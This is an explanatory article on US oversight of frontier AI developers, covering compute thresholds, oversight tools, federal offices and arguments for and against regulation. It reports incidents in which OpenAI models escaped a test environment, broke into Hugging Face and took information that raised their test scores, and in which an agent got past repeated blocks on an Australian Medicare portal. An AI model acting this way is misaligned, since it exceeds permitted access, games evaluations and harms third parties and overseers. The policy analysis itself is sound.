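# Government oversight of frontier AI and the question of who should lead national AI policy

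## What oversight of frontier AI means and which US offices share it

Government oversight of frontier AI is the supervision, by public authorities, of the companies that build the most capable AI models. It ranges from asking a company what it has built to requiring permission before a release. Few companies build these models; in the United States they are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Two years ago, most people knew AI as a tool for looking things up and making pictures. By December 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), frontier models were solving complex, multi-step problems on their own, and some had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

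About ten federal offices share oversight of frontier AI developers, and no single agency supervises them. Most of these offices can only advise, test models by invitation, or attach terms to a contract. The rules that are written specifically for frontier developers and carry penalties come from the states, starting with California.

### How rules pick out a frontier model

A frontier model usually means one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. That definition is too vague for a law, so lawmakers use a measurable quantity instead. Developers need to know whether the law will apply to a model, ideally before they pay to train it.

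State laws define frontier AI mainly by the computing power used to train it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, produces general rather than specialised output, and can adapt to many different tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion). New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold. The act does not cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

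Lawmakers then use revenue or spending to decide which developers carry the heavier duties. California sets its threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. New York first used computing costs, with thresholds of more than $5 million on one model and $100 million in total, but dropped that test when it amended the law in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A bill now before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines revenue with spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development; for a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The low revenue threshold for "large" developers could cover a company that spends billions on training before it sells much, while a test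 like California's would leave that company with only the lighter duties.

The third measure is tested capability, which the federal government uses in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, a model is a "covered frontier model" if the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's codebreaking and cybersecurity agency, decides that its hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The order contains no figure for computing power.

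Each measure is incomplete. Computing power is easy to count in advance, but it is an input, and better methods can produce the same ability from less of it. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need a further law. The FRONTIER Act would let an official adjust the thresholds, but only upwards. The official could therefore exempt ordinary models as they grow past the current thresholds, but could not extend coverage to a dangerous model trained with little computing power.

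A capability test directly measures what makes a model dangerous, but running one requires access to the model. Under the June order, the developer decides whether to submit the model for testing. The test is also limited to cyber capability, so the ability to help design a pathogen would not make a model "covered."

### The tools, from weakest to strongest

Most proposals for oversight draw on the same seven tools.

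- Voluntary commitments: a company promises to do something, such as letting outsiders review its safety work, and faces no legal penalty merely for breaking the promise.
- Disclosure: a developer must publish specified information, for example how it assesses and limits severe risks.
- Incident reporting: a developer must tell the government about serious failures within a set time.
- Independent evaluation: a body outside the company tests the model, or audits whether the company follows its own safety plan.
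- Corrective orders: an authority instructs a developer to repair a particular fault, with a penalty for refusing.
- Power to block a release: an authority may stop or suspend a model that it finds too dangerous.
- Licensing: nobody may train or release a model until an authority has approved it.

The order is rough because a lot depends on the drafting. For example, independent evaluation is voluntary in today's federal testing programme but would be required every year for large developers under the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

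Which incidents developers must report depends heavily on how the law defines them. In California, a frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that escaped from a test and hurt nobody could therefore go unreported, unless it had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not require injury for either event.

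The last two tools differ in who has to act. If officials have a power to block, a release goes ahead unless they step in and justify doing so. Licensing makes a release wait for their approval, so an understaffed office can hold up an entire industry by doing nothing. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering something close to licensing. The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of products before sale. Trump signed an order a few weeks later, but nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

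### Which federal offices hold which powers

Many of the tasks in this table come from the June order, number 14409, but the binding powers in the right-hand column come from older laws or from contracts.

| Office | Share of the work | Legal power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Advises the president; its director is consulted on the capability threshold | None |
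| National Cyber Director | Coordinates federal cybersecurity policy | None |
| White House chief of staff | Manages the president's staff and settles who handles what | None beyond the president's own |
| Commerce: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models for national security risks | None; developers take part by agreement |
| Commerce: export controls | Controls which chips and technology may go abroad | Binding licence requirements |
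| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI can find | None in this role; companies join voluntarily |
| NSA | Decides which models are "covered" | None; the label carries no duty |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Protects civilian federal networks | None in this role; its binding directives go to civilian agencies |
| Pentagon | Buys and uses frontier models | The terms of its contracts |
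| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Polices business conduct | Can act against unfair or deceptive practices |
| Justice Department | Prosecutes crimes that people commit with AI | Criminal prosecution and civil suits |

The White House offices matter because of their access to the president, and that access depends on who holds the posts. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) identifies the science adviser in the June order as the director of OSTP. The order also gives the chief of staff a say, through the National Cyber Director, and both posts changed hands in November. Stephen Miller replaced Susie Wiles as chief of staff on 9 November (Whisnant, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*, 2026). Later that month, Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace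 Sean Cairncross as National Cyber Director in an acting capacity (MeriTalk, *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*).

The Commerce Department has both a very weak tool for overseeing frontier AI and the strongest one. Its testing office, CAISI, tests only what developers agree to show it, but its export-control officials can issue binding orders and did so heavily in 2026. In June, the department used this power on models from Anthropic, an American developer, which withdrew two of them from the public until the controls were lifted at the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that in November the officials issued a rule on Chinese developers' renting of restricted chips through overseas data centres, and a week later added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist.

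The FTC and the Justice Department rely on laws that predate frontier AI. Under the June order, the attorney general prioritizes cases against people who use AI to break into computers, using existing statutes on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud. Those statutes apply more readily to a person who misuses a model than to the company that trained it. The Justice Department also has an AI Litigation Task Force, formed in January 2026, but it targets state AI laws. An FTC policy statement meant to support that effort had stalled as of May, according to the National Law Review.

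### The government's own use of AI

A chief AI officer in a federal agency promotes the agency's own use of AI and makes sure it follows the rules, but has no part in overseeing companies such as OpenAI or Google. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, requires agencies to name a chief AI officer. The Biden administration introduced the requirement, and Trump's OMB renewed it in April 2025 in memo M-25-21.

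Many of these officials hold the role alongside another job. FedScoop's *Here are the agency officials leading AI deployment under Trump* identified 17 of the roughly two dozen members of the government's Chief AI Officer Council, and five of the 17 were also their agency's chief information officer. Above them is a federal chief AI officer at OMB. OMB confirmed to MeriTalk that Greg Barbaccia, already the federal chief information officer, took on that title in July 2025. He left both posts at the end of August 2026. Several people told FedScoop for *EPA CIO Carter Farmer picked to be the new federal CIO* that the White House has chosen Carter Farmer of the Environmental Protection Agency as federal chief information officer. It is unclear whether Farmer will also get the AI title.

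The Pentagon's role falls between using AI and overseeing it. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a later directive about military and intelligence use. These agreements are for government use of AI, but a customer that large can write conditions into its contracts, which gives it some influence over how a developer behaves for as long as the developer wants the business.

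### Statutes, executive orders and titles

How much an office can do, and how long it lasts, depends largely on the legal form behind it.

A statute is a law that Congress passes. It can impose duties on private companies, set penalties and create an office with its own powers. It stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 took effect at the start of 2021 and has remained in force through two changes of president.

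An executive order is a president's instruction to officials in the executive branch. It carries a number, appears in the Federal Register and must cite the authority behind it, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains. A president can use one to tell officials how to use their existing powers, but not to create a new duty for a private company. That limit probably helps explain why the June order left developers free to refuse.

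The same limit came up in December 2025, when Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reply of Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, that "an executive order can’t block states". DeSantis was right that an order can't override state law by itself. Congress can do that by statute (lawyers call this preemption), while an order can direct government lawyers to go to court or put conditions on some federal grants.

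Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on safe and secure AI, in October 2023. Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025, and within days told officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

The informal title "AI czar" is weaker still. It is the press's name for whoever the president asks to coordinate AI policy. No statute defines the role, and the Senate does not vote on it. Any legal power the holder has comes from another post. Jay Clayton, the czar since 4 October 2026, heads a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He is also director of national intelligence, which gives him authority over spy agencies but not AI developers. The task force's name follows from an order of 29 September,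 in which Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* points out that the technology is the same.

Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI as of 4 December 2026, when Associated Press found several bills and drafts in circulation but no consensus on what a final law would contain. Congress has, however, made sharing AI-generated deepfakes and "revenge porn" a crime, as Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* notes, and its defence act for 2026 includes provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills from a bipartisan AI package cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control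 in January. Lawmakers have yet to agree on whether a federal law should displace existing state rules.

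## The arguments for and against government oversight of frontier AI

Supporters of government oversight of frontier AI argue that developers, left to themselves, will take more risk than the public would accept. Opponents can agree that AI can do harm and still argue that existing law deals with it well enough, or that a new regulator would make matters worse. Much of the disagreement is over two factual questions: how bad the worst accidents could be, and how well a government could prevent them.

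### The 2023 case for regulation

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early and detailed case for regulating the most capable models. They worried about models that could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks or evade human control. They did not think the models of 2023 could do these things. But nobody could reliably predict when such abilities would appear, so they thought regulators should assume the next generation might have them. They described three problems that make these models hard to regulate.

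One argument for oversight is that frontier models can have unexpected capabilities. A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as answering questions in Persian, have sometimes appeared abruptly, though researchers dispute how abrupt these jumps are. Developers can't test for every skill because there are too many possible tasks. A model can also gain abilities after release, when users train it further, connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it.

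Another concern is unsafe deployment. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get past the refusals. Whether a request is harmful also often depends on facts the developer can't see. For example, people can use a model's ability to write persuasive text for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

The last is proliferation. Training a frontier model costs far more than running one, so many more people can misuse a model than could build it. Models spread when developers publish them, someone steals them or rivals reproduce them. In 2023 reproducing a model usually took a year or two, but a leak can spread one much faster. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of a model called LLaMA, and within a week people had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms.

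The three problems make each other worse. A developer may release a model without knowing that it has a dangerous ability, and the model may be out of anyone's control before someone discovers it. Rules for particular settings, such as hospitals or power grids, would come too late to stop this. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted oversight to begin during development. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements so that officials could see what companies were building, and some means of enforcement, with licensing as one option. They also warned that a badly designed system could stifle innovation.

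In 2023 this argument was mostly about what might happen. It also did not explain why a company that stands to lose its reputation, and perhaps its business, would not deal with these problems on its own. The arguments that follow are attempts to answer that question.

### Harm to outsiders

The most general argument for oversight comes from economics:

1. A developer collects the income from a model, while other people bear much of the harm if the model causes an accident.
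2. Many of those people are not customers and have no say in how much care the developer takes.
3. A company that counts only its own gains and losses will therefore take too little care, and the government has a reason to step in.

Economists call a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders, such as pollution, an externality. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, bore such a cost in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that they obtained information there that raised their test scores. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

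*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents (models that act on their own over many steps) got into outside systems. With incidents at OpenAI and three other leading developers, it is hard to blame one careless team.

An externality doesn't by itself justify a regulator, because courts can order a company to pay for the damage it does to others. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a strong financial reason to be careful. Advocates of oversight therefore need to explain why the threat of a lawsuit would not be enough.

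### What only the developer knows

One explanation is that victims and officials often don't know what happened, so victims can't identify whom to sue and governments can't respond. The developer usually finds out first, but it has reasons to keep quiet, such as embarrassment, legal risk, or wanting to finish its own investigation. If this explanation is right, the law should require developers to disclose incidents.

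Australia waited unusually long, 84 days, to be told that an OpenAI agent had got past repeated blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent first accessed the portal on 18 June 2026 while researching public spending on medicine. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the agency that runs the portal on 10 September by emailing a public inbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

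The Hugging Face case moved faster, with OpenAI identifying its models as the attackers five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. But Booth points out that no law required OpenAI to do so, because the incident fell short of the reporting thresholds in California and New York. OpenAI's report also describes two earlier warning signs: agents communicated with each other in unexpected ways in May, and agents caused an outage in early July. Officials with a right to that information could at least have asked what the company was doing about it.

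Some members of Congress have asked AI companies for information and been dissatisfied with the response. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members in a request to OpenAI and Anthropic in August, and concluded in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither company had been open enough. A week later Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, began an investigation and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*.

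One reasonable reply is that companies sometimes need to delay disclosure. Publishing the details of a security flaw before anyone has repaired it helps attackers, and OpenAI's own reporting framework has a slower track for incidents that affect third parties. This is a good reason to delay telling the public, but a much weaker reason to delay telling the victim, who may need to repair the flaw.

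The other reply is that penalties could discourage companies from looking for misbehaviour by their models. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its models' activity, and a company that expects a fine for whatever it finds may review less. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by punishing late reports and concealment more heavily than the incidents themselves. They probably can't remove it, since a report may still lead to a lawsuit.

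### Competition between developers

Companies may also take too little care because they are racing each other. Thorough testing takes time, and a developer that delays a release to do it may lose customers and staff to rivals. Its caution also won't make the world much safer if a rival releases a similar model anyway. So each developer may want everyone to slow down but refuse to do it alone. A rule that binds all of them would solve this problem.

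In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said that the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown the same week. In November Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that a good future probably requires "the whole industry" to change course. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* covers his post and the reaction to it.

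These statements are only moderate evidence. An executive risks little by calling for a slowdown that depends on everyone else, and a leading company might benefit from a rule that keeps its competitors behind. Coxon's account is stronger evidence because it came with a resignation, but it is one person's view of two companies.

Developers could also agree to police themselves, but a company gains the most from breaking such an agreement when its rivals are keeping to it. Someone therefore has to check compliance and penalize violations, and a government is the obvious candidate. But a national government can only do this for companies within its reach, and this limit is the basis for the objection about China.

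### Harms larger than the company

Lawsuits would fail to deter some risks even if victims always knew whom to sue, courts worked perfectly and there was no race, because a company can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem.

A hypothetical company can earn $2 billion by releasing a model, but the release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster costing $500 billion. The company's total assets are $100 billion.

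| | Society as a whole | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $2bn | $2bn |
| Loss if the disaster happens | $500bn | $100bn |
| Expected loss (1% of the line above) | $5bn | $1bn |
| Expected result | –$3bn | +$1bn |

The company releases the model, although the expected harm is more than twice the gain. The release stops being worthwhile for society once the chance of disaster passes 0.4%, but for the company only at 2%. Between those figures, a company that considers only its finances will make the wrong choice, even under a perfect system of liability.

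The same gap affects spending on safety. Suppose another $1.5 billion of testing would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. This would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm but save the company only $0.5 billion in expected payments, so the company would skip the testing.

The example counts only the company's income as a benefit of the release, but customers usually get more from a product than they pay for it. If customers gained another $4 billion, society would benefit overall and the release would be the right choice. The example also leaves out executives' other concerns, such as protecting their reputations, staying out of prison and not causing a disaster. However, a company could widen the gap by putting its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets.

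Compulsory insurance could be a remedy that doesn't require an official to judge models. An insurer covering the full $500 billion would charge at least $5 billion, and the company would drop the release or make it safer. But the insurer would need to be able to pay $500 billion and to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. For the largest risks, the remaining option is for someone to set requirements before the harm occurs.

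The argument is sound if AI could realistically cause more harm than a company can pay for. If the worst plausible accident costs $5 billion, a company with $100 billion can pay for it, and this reason for oversight no longer applies.

### How strong the evidence of severe danger is

The incidents of 2026 show that frontier models can break through real security controls and enter real systems without anyone intending it. The incidents do not show catastrophic harm, and the immediate damage at Hugging Face was limited, but Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

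These incidents also have a partly ordinary explanation. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has worked on safety at nuclear plants, told Booth that OpenAI's test environment was never truly sealed, since the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect their most sensitive systems from the internet. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour. This suggests that better containment would prevent many such incidents. It is also some evidence for oversight, since one of the world's best-funded developers had not taken that precaution.

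For biology, the best experimental evidence points towards less danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

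Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial therefore found no significant benefit on its main measure. Success rates on the individual tasks did not differ significantly either. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual model.

This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into capable virologists within two months. It also shows that models' scores on written biology tests, where they were already beating experts, are a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory.

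The trial is much weaker evidence that AI gives no help at all. So few people in either group finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Other results lean towards some benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

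The trial also provides little evidence about the models of December 2026, which are far more capable, or about users who already have some training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. But in one respect the trial was easier than real life, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

The evidence differs by type of danger. In hacking, models have already done unintended things outside the laboratory, while in biology the case for severe danger relies more on extrapolating from tests and trends. Someone confident that the extrapolation is wrong has good reason to support only light rules. Without that confidence, waiting for proof is risky because it could come in the form of a disaster.

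### Whether existing law is enough

David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar before Jay Clayton, argues that liability and criminal law are sufficient. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Hacking, fraud and careless injury are already illegal or grounds for a lawsuit.
2. These laws apply whether or not the wrongdoer used AI.
3. A special regulator for AI would therefore add costs and delays without adding much protection.

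Some people who worry a great deal about AI support turning to existing law first. Jose and Thomas report that Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, responded to the Medicare breach by saying that policymakers should first consider enforcing the laws they have, such as those against breaking into computers. Existing law also has an advantage over a regulator because courts look at what happened, so nobody has to predict which models are dangerous.

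An Australian task force is examining whether anyone committed an offence in the Medicare case and whether current law is fit for AI. Intent is likely to be a difficulty, because hacking laws generally target people who mean to gain access, and OpenAI says its models took actions the company did not intend. If nobody meant to break in, a prosecutor may have no one to charge, even though a person who did the same thing would be guilty.

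Lawsuits avoid this problem, since a company can be liable for carelessness. But they work only if the victim knows who caused the harm and the company can pay. Existing law therefore looks adequate for moderate, easily traced harms, which probably make up most of the harm AI does, but inadequate for very large harms and those the developer can keep secret. Supporters of oversight could accept most of Sacks's argument and still want a reporting duty and some control over the most extreme risks.

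### The race with China

The second objection is about national security. Its proponents argue that the United States benefits from leading China in AI, and that American rules slow down American developers while Chinese developers don't have to follow them. On this view, strict oversight gives up the lead and leaves the most capable models under the control of a government that the United States trusts less.

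Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that regulation would slow companies down only slightly. A rule that applies above a high threshold of computing power would affect only a few very large companies, each training a frontier model once or twice a year. These companies already assess risks when they plan a training run, so sharing the assessment with a government would add little work.

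Belfield's argument seems right for notices and reports, but it is less convincing for the stronger measures he also discusses, such as official approval before training or release. The main burden of those measures is delay. The paperwork might cost almost nothing compared with the training, but a three-month wait for a decision could matter a lot if the American lead is only a few months. The argument also assumes that frontier training will remain so expensive that only the largest companies can afford it, and Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms could undermine this assumption.

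Security can also be a reason for rules. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had protections likely to stop organised cybercriminals, let alone a foreign state. An American lead isn't worth much if China can steal it, so requiring companies to guard their model weights might protect that lead even if it slowed the companies slightly.

However, restricting access also creates security risks. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) argues that unequal access to strong models makes software harder to secure. The people who defend ordinary systems need good models too, and rules that kept the best ones inside a few companies would leave those defenders worse equipped.

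### Capture by the largest companies

Regulators sometimes end up serving the companies they supervise, which economists call regulatory capture. The companies know the most about the technology, care the most about the details and can afford the most lobbyists. Complicated rules may also suit large companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over far more income than a start-up can. If regulatory capture happens with frontier AI, oversight would protect the leading developers from competition without making anyone safer.

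Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) warned that the prospect of revenue motivated some of the people demanding AI policy. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*. In September 2026, OpenAI itself was asking Congress for mandatory national requirements, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

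A company's support doesn't make a rule bad. OpenAI might want national rules because it is worried about safety, because it wants one set of rules instead of many, or because it hopes to write them. A company's actions when a particular bill is close to passing are more useful evidence than its general support for regulation. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said in a public post that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it. According to Bores, the version the legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident, but the version the governor signed did not.

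If Bores is right, the main danger is a weak rule that looks strong. This concern is serious, but it is an odd reason to have no rule, since lobbyists who want a weak rule would benefit even more from having none. High thresholds would partly address the concern about start-ups by exempting small companies, but they would not stop large companies from shaping the rules that apply to them.

### Whether officials know enough

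Officials have to understand the models to supervise developers well. Most of the people who understand them work for the developers, at salaries that governments struggle to match. Officials who lack that knowledge could approve dangerous models, block harmless ones, or accept whatever companies tell them.

Australia's government did not look well prepared in September. Its systems had failed to detect the breach of the Medicare portal. OpenAI's email arrived in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency took another five days to report it to the country's cybersecurity centre, according to Tom's Hardware. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes further delays and worries in Canberra, revealed in emails and texts.

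Reporting duties and access to models for testing would help remedy part of this ignorance, because officials can't develop expertise about models they never see and incidents they never hear about. Governments can also rely on outside experts, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed.

Even developers don't fully understand their models, and an official with less access is unlikely to find every ability the developers miss. An agency needs little expertise to receive an incident report and pass on a warning, but a great deal to decide that a model is safe enough to release. Without that expertise, it would tend to approve everything or nothing. Lack of expertise is therefore a good argument against licensing by an understaffed office, but not against disclosure.

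### Political favouritism

The last objection is that officials could abuse their power even if they understood the technology perfectly. An official who can delay a product can do serious damage to the company that makes it. A government might use that power against companies that criticise it, or go easy on companies that support it. Even if it never did so openly, developers might adjust their behaviour to please whoever was in office.

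This worry became concrete in 2026, when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that the government had the right to stop buying from Anthropic, and even had good reasons to. But the label, if it held, would also require companies such as Amazon and Google to keep Anthropic's models out of their Pentagon work. Patel saw this as a threat to destroy a business for refusing the government's terms. Critics of oversight can also cite the June export-control order against Anthropic as a sign of favouritism or haste.

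The government took both actions under powers it already had, so refusing to create a regulator would not have protected Anthropic. A well-written statute might even help, by stating the grounds on which officials can act, requiring them to give evidence and letting the company appeal to a court. But it would also give officials another power to abuse, and the risk of abuse depends largely on how much discretion the statute leaves them. Licensing leaves them the most, and it also raises constitutional questions about free speech.

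### A position between the camps

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that both sides of the wider argument about AI tend to overlook something. They sort opinions by whether a person takes seriously that AI could transform society, and whether that person takes seriously the obstacles that slow such a transformation.

One camp expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Many AI chief executives hold this view, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe. The opposite camp understands the obstacles very well, but treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues differ from both camps. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to change a great deal, at a pace that depends more on people and organisations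 than on the models. Their position builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compared AI with electricity and the internet.

They think society needs many defences against AI's risks, and that the most neglected is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For hacking, this would include finding and repairing software flaws before attackers use them. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection that still works when malicious people have a dangerous model. Anderljung and colleagues responded differently to the proliferation problem in 2023. If a similar model will be available elsewhere within a year, blocking a release delays access by a year at most, and the benefit depends on how people use that time.

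Resilience and oversight can work together. A hospital can prepare better for attacks by AI agents if developers have to report what their agents did during tests. The harder question is whether institutions can adapt quickly enough. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to making the status quo a goal in itself. A power to delay releases becomes more valuable if institutions adapt more slowly than models improve, because resilience may come too late for the first serious harm. That power could be much less necessary if the models' effects spread as gradually as Kapoor and colleagues expect, since reporting duties and better defences could deal with most of the risk.

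## Coordinating offices that Congress created: drugs, cybersecurity and the National AI Initiative

Several federal offices share the work on frontier AI, so oversight needs someone to coordinate them. In the United States, that person usually works in the White House and does not command any agency. Congress can still give a coordinator legal powers, and three existing laws show how much those powers can vary.

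In 1988 Congress created the Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP), whose director the press calls the drug czar. The defence act for fiscal 2021 created the post of National Cyber Director. The same act contained the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which required the government to set up an office to help coordinate federal AI research.

| | Drug office | National Cyber Director | National AI Initiative Office |
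|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | President | President | Director of OSTP |
| Senate vote | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power over agency budgets | Reviews and certifies requests; can block some shifts of money | Reviews requests and advises | None |
| Staff | 72 full-time equivalents | About 55 in August 2022 | No number in the law, only "sufficient staff" |
| Whom the head answers to | President; must testify to Congress | President; reports to Congress every year | Director of OSTP |

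### What each law provides

The drug director has the strongest position. Under the U.S. Code section *Appointment and duties of Director and Deputy Directors*, the director ranks with the heads of Cabinet departments and serves for as long as the president wishes. The director can't hold any other federal post. That rule would forbid an arrangement like that of Jay Clayton, who runs the AI task force alongside an intelligence job. The director must appear before congressional committees to represent the government's drug policy. Under a neighbouring section, the office's place in the White House does not limit Congress's access to its documents or staff.

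Besides reviewing budgets, the director has some direct control over money Congress has already approved. An agency needs the director's consent before it asks Congress to move more than $5 million of drug money, or more than 10% of a programme or account. The request goes ahead if the director doesn't reply within 30 days, and the agency can appeal a refusal to the president. The director can also use a "fund control notice" to direct when an agency spends its drug money and on which activities. A notice can't contradict a law or a specific appropriation, and officials who ignore one risk suspension or dismissal.

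The office is small. ONDCP's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (2025) requested $21.8 million for operations and 72 full-time-equivalent staff. According to ONDCP's *2026 National Drug Control Strategy Released* (2026), the office coordinates 19 agencies and oversees a $44 billion budget, roughly 2,000 times that request.

The National Cyber Director also needs Senate confirmation but has much weaker powers. The U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director* makes the director the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy. The director reviews agencies' budget proposals and advises their heads whether the proposals fit national cyber strategy, but agencies can ignore the advice. The director also can't interfere with criminal investigations, military operations or intelligence work. Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* concludes that the director has no independent authority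 beyond hiring staff.

One appointment partly made up for this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2022 that one of the deputy cyber directors also worked as the federal chief information security officer at OMB, the agency that assembles the president's budget. The statute does not require this arrangement, so it depended on who held the posts.

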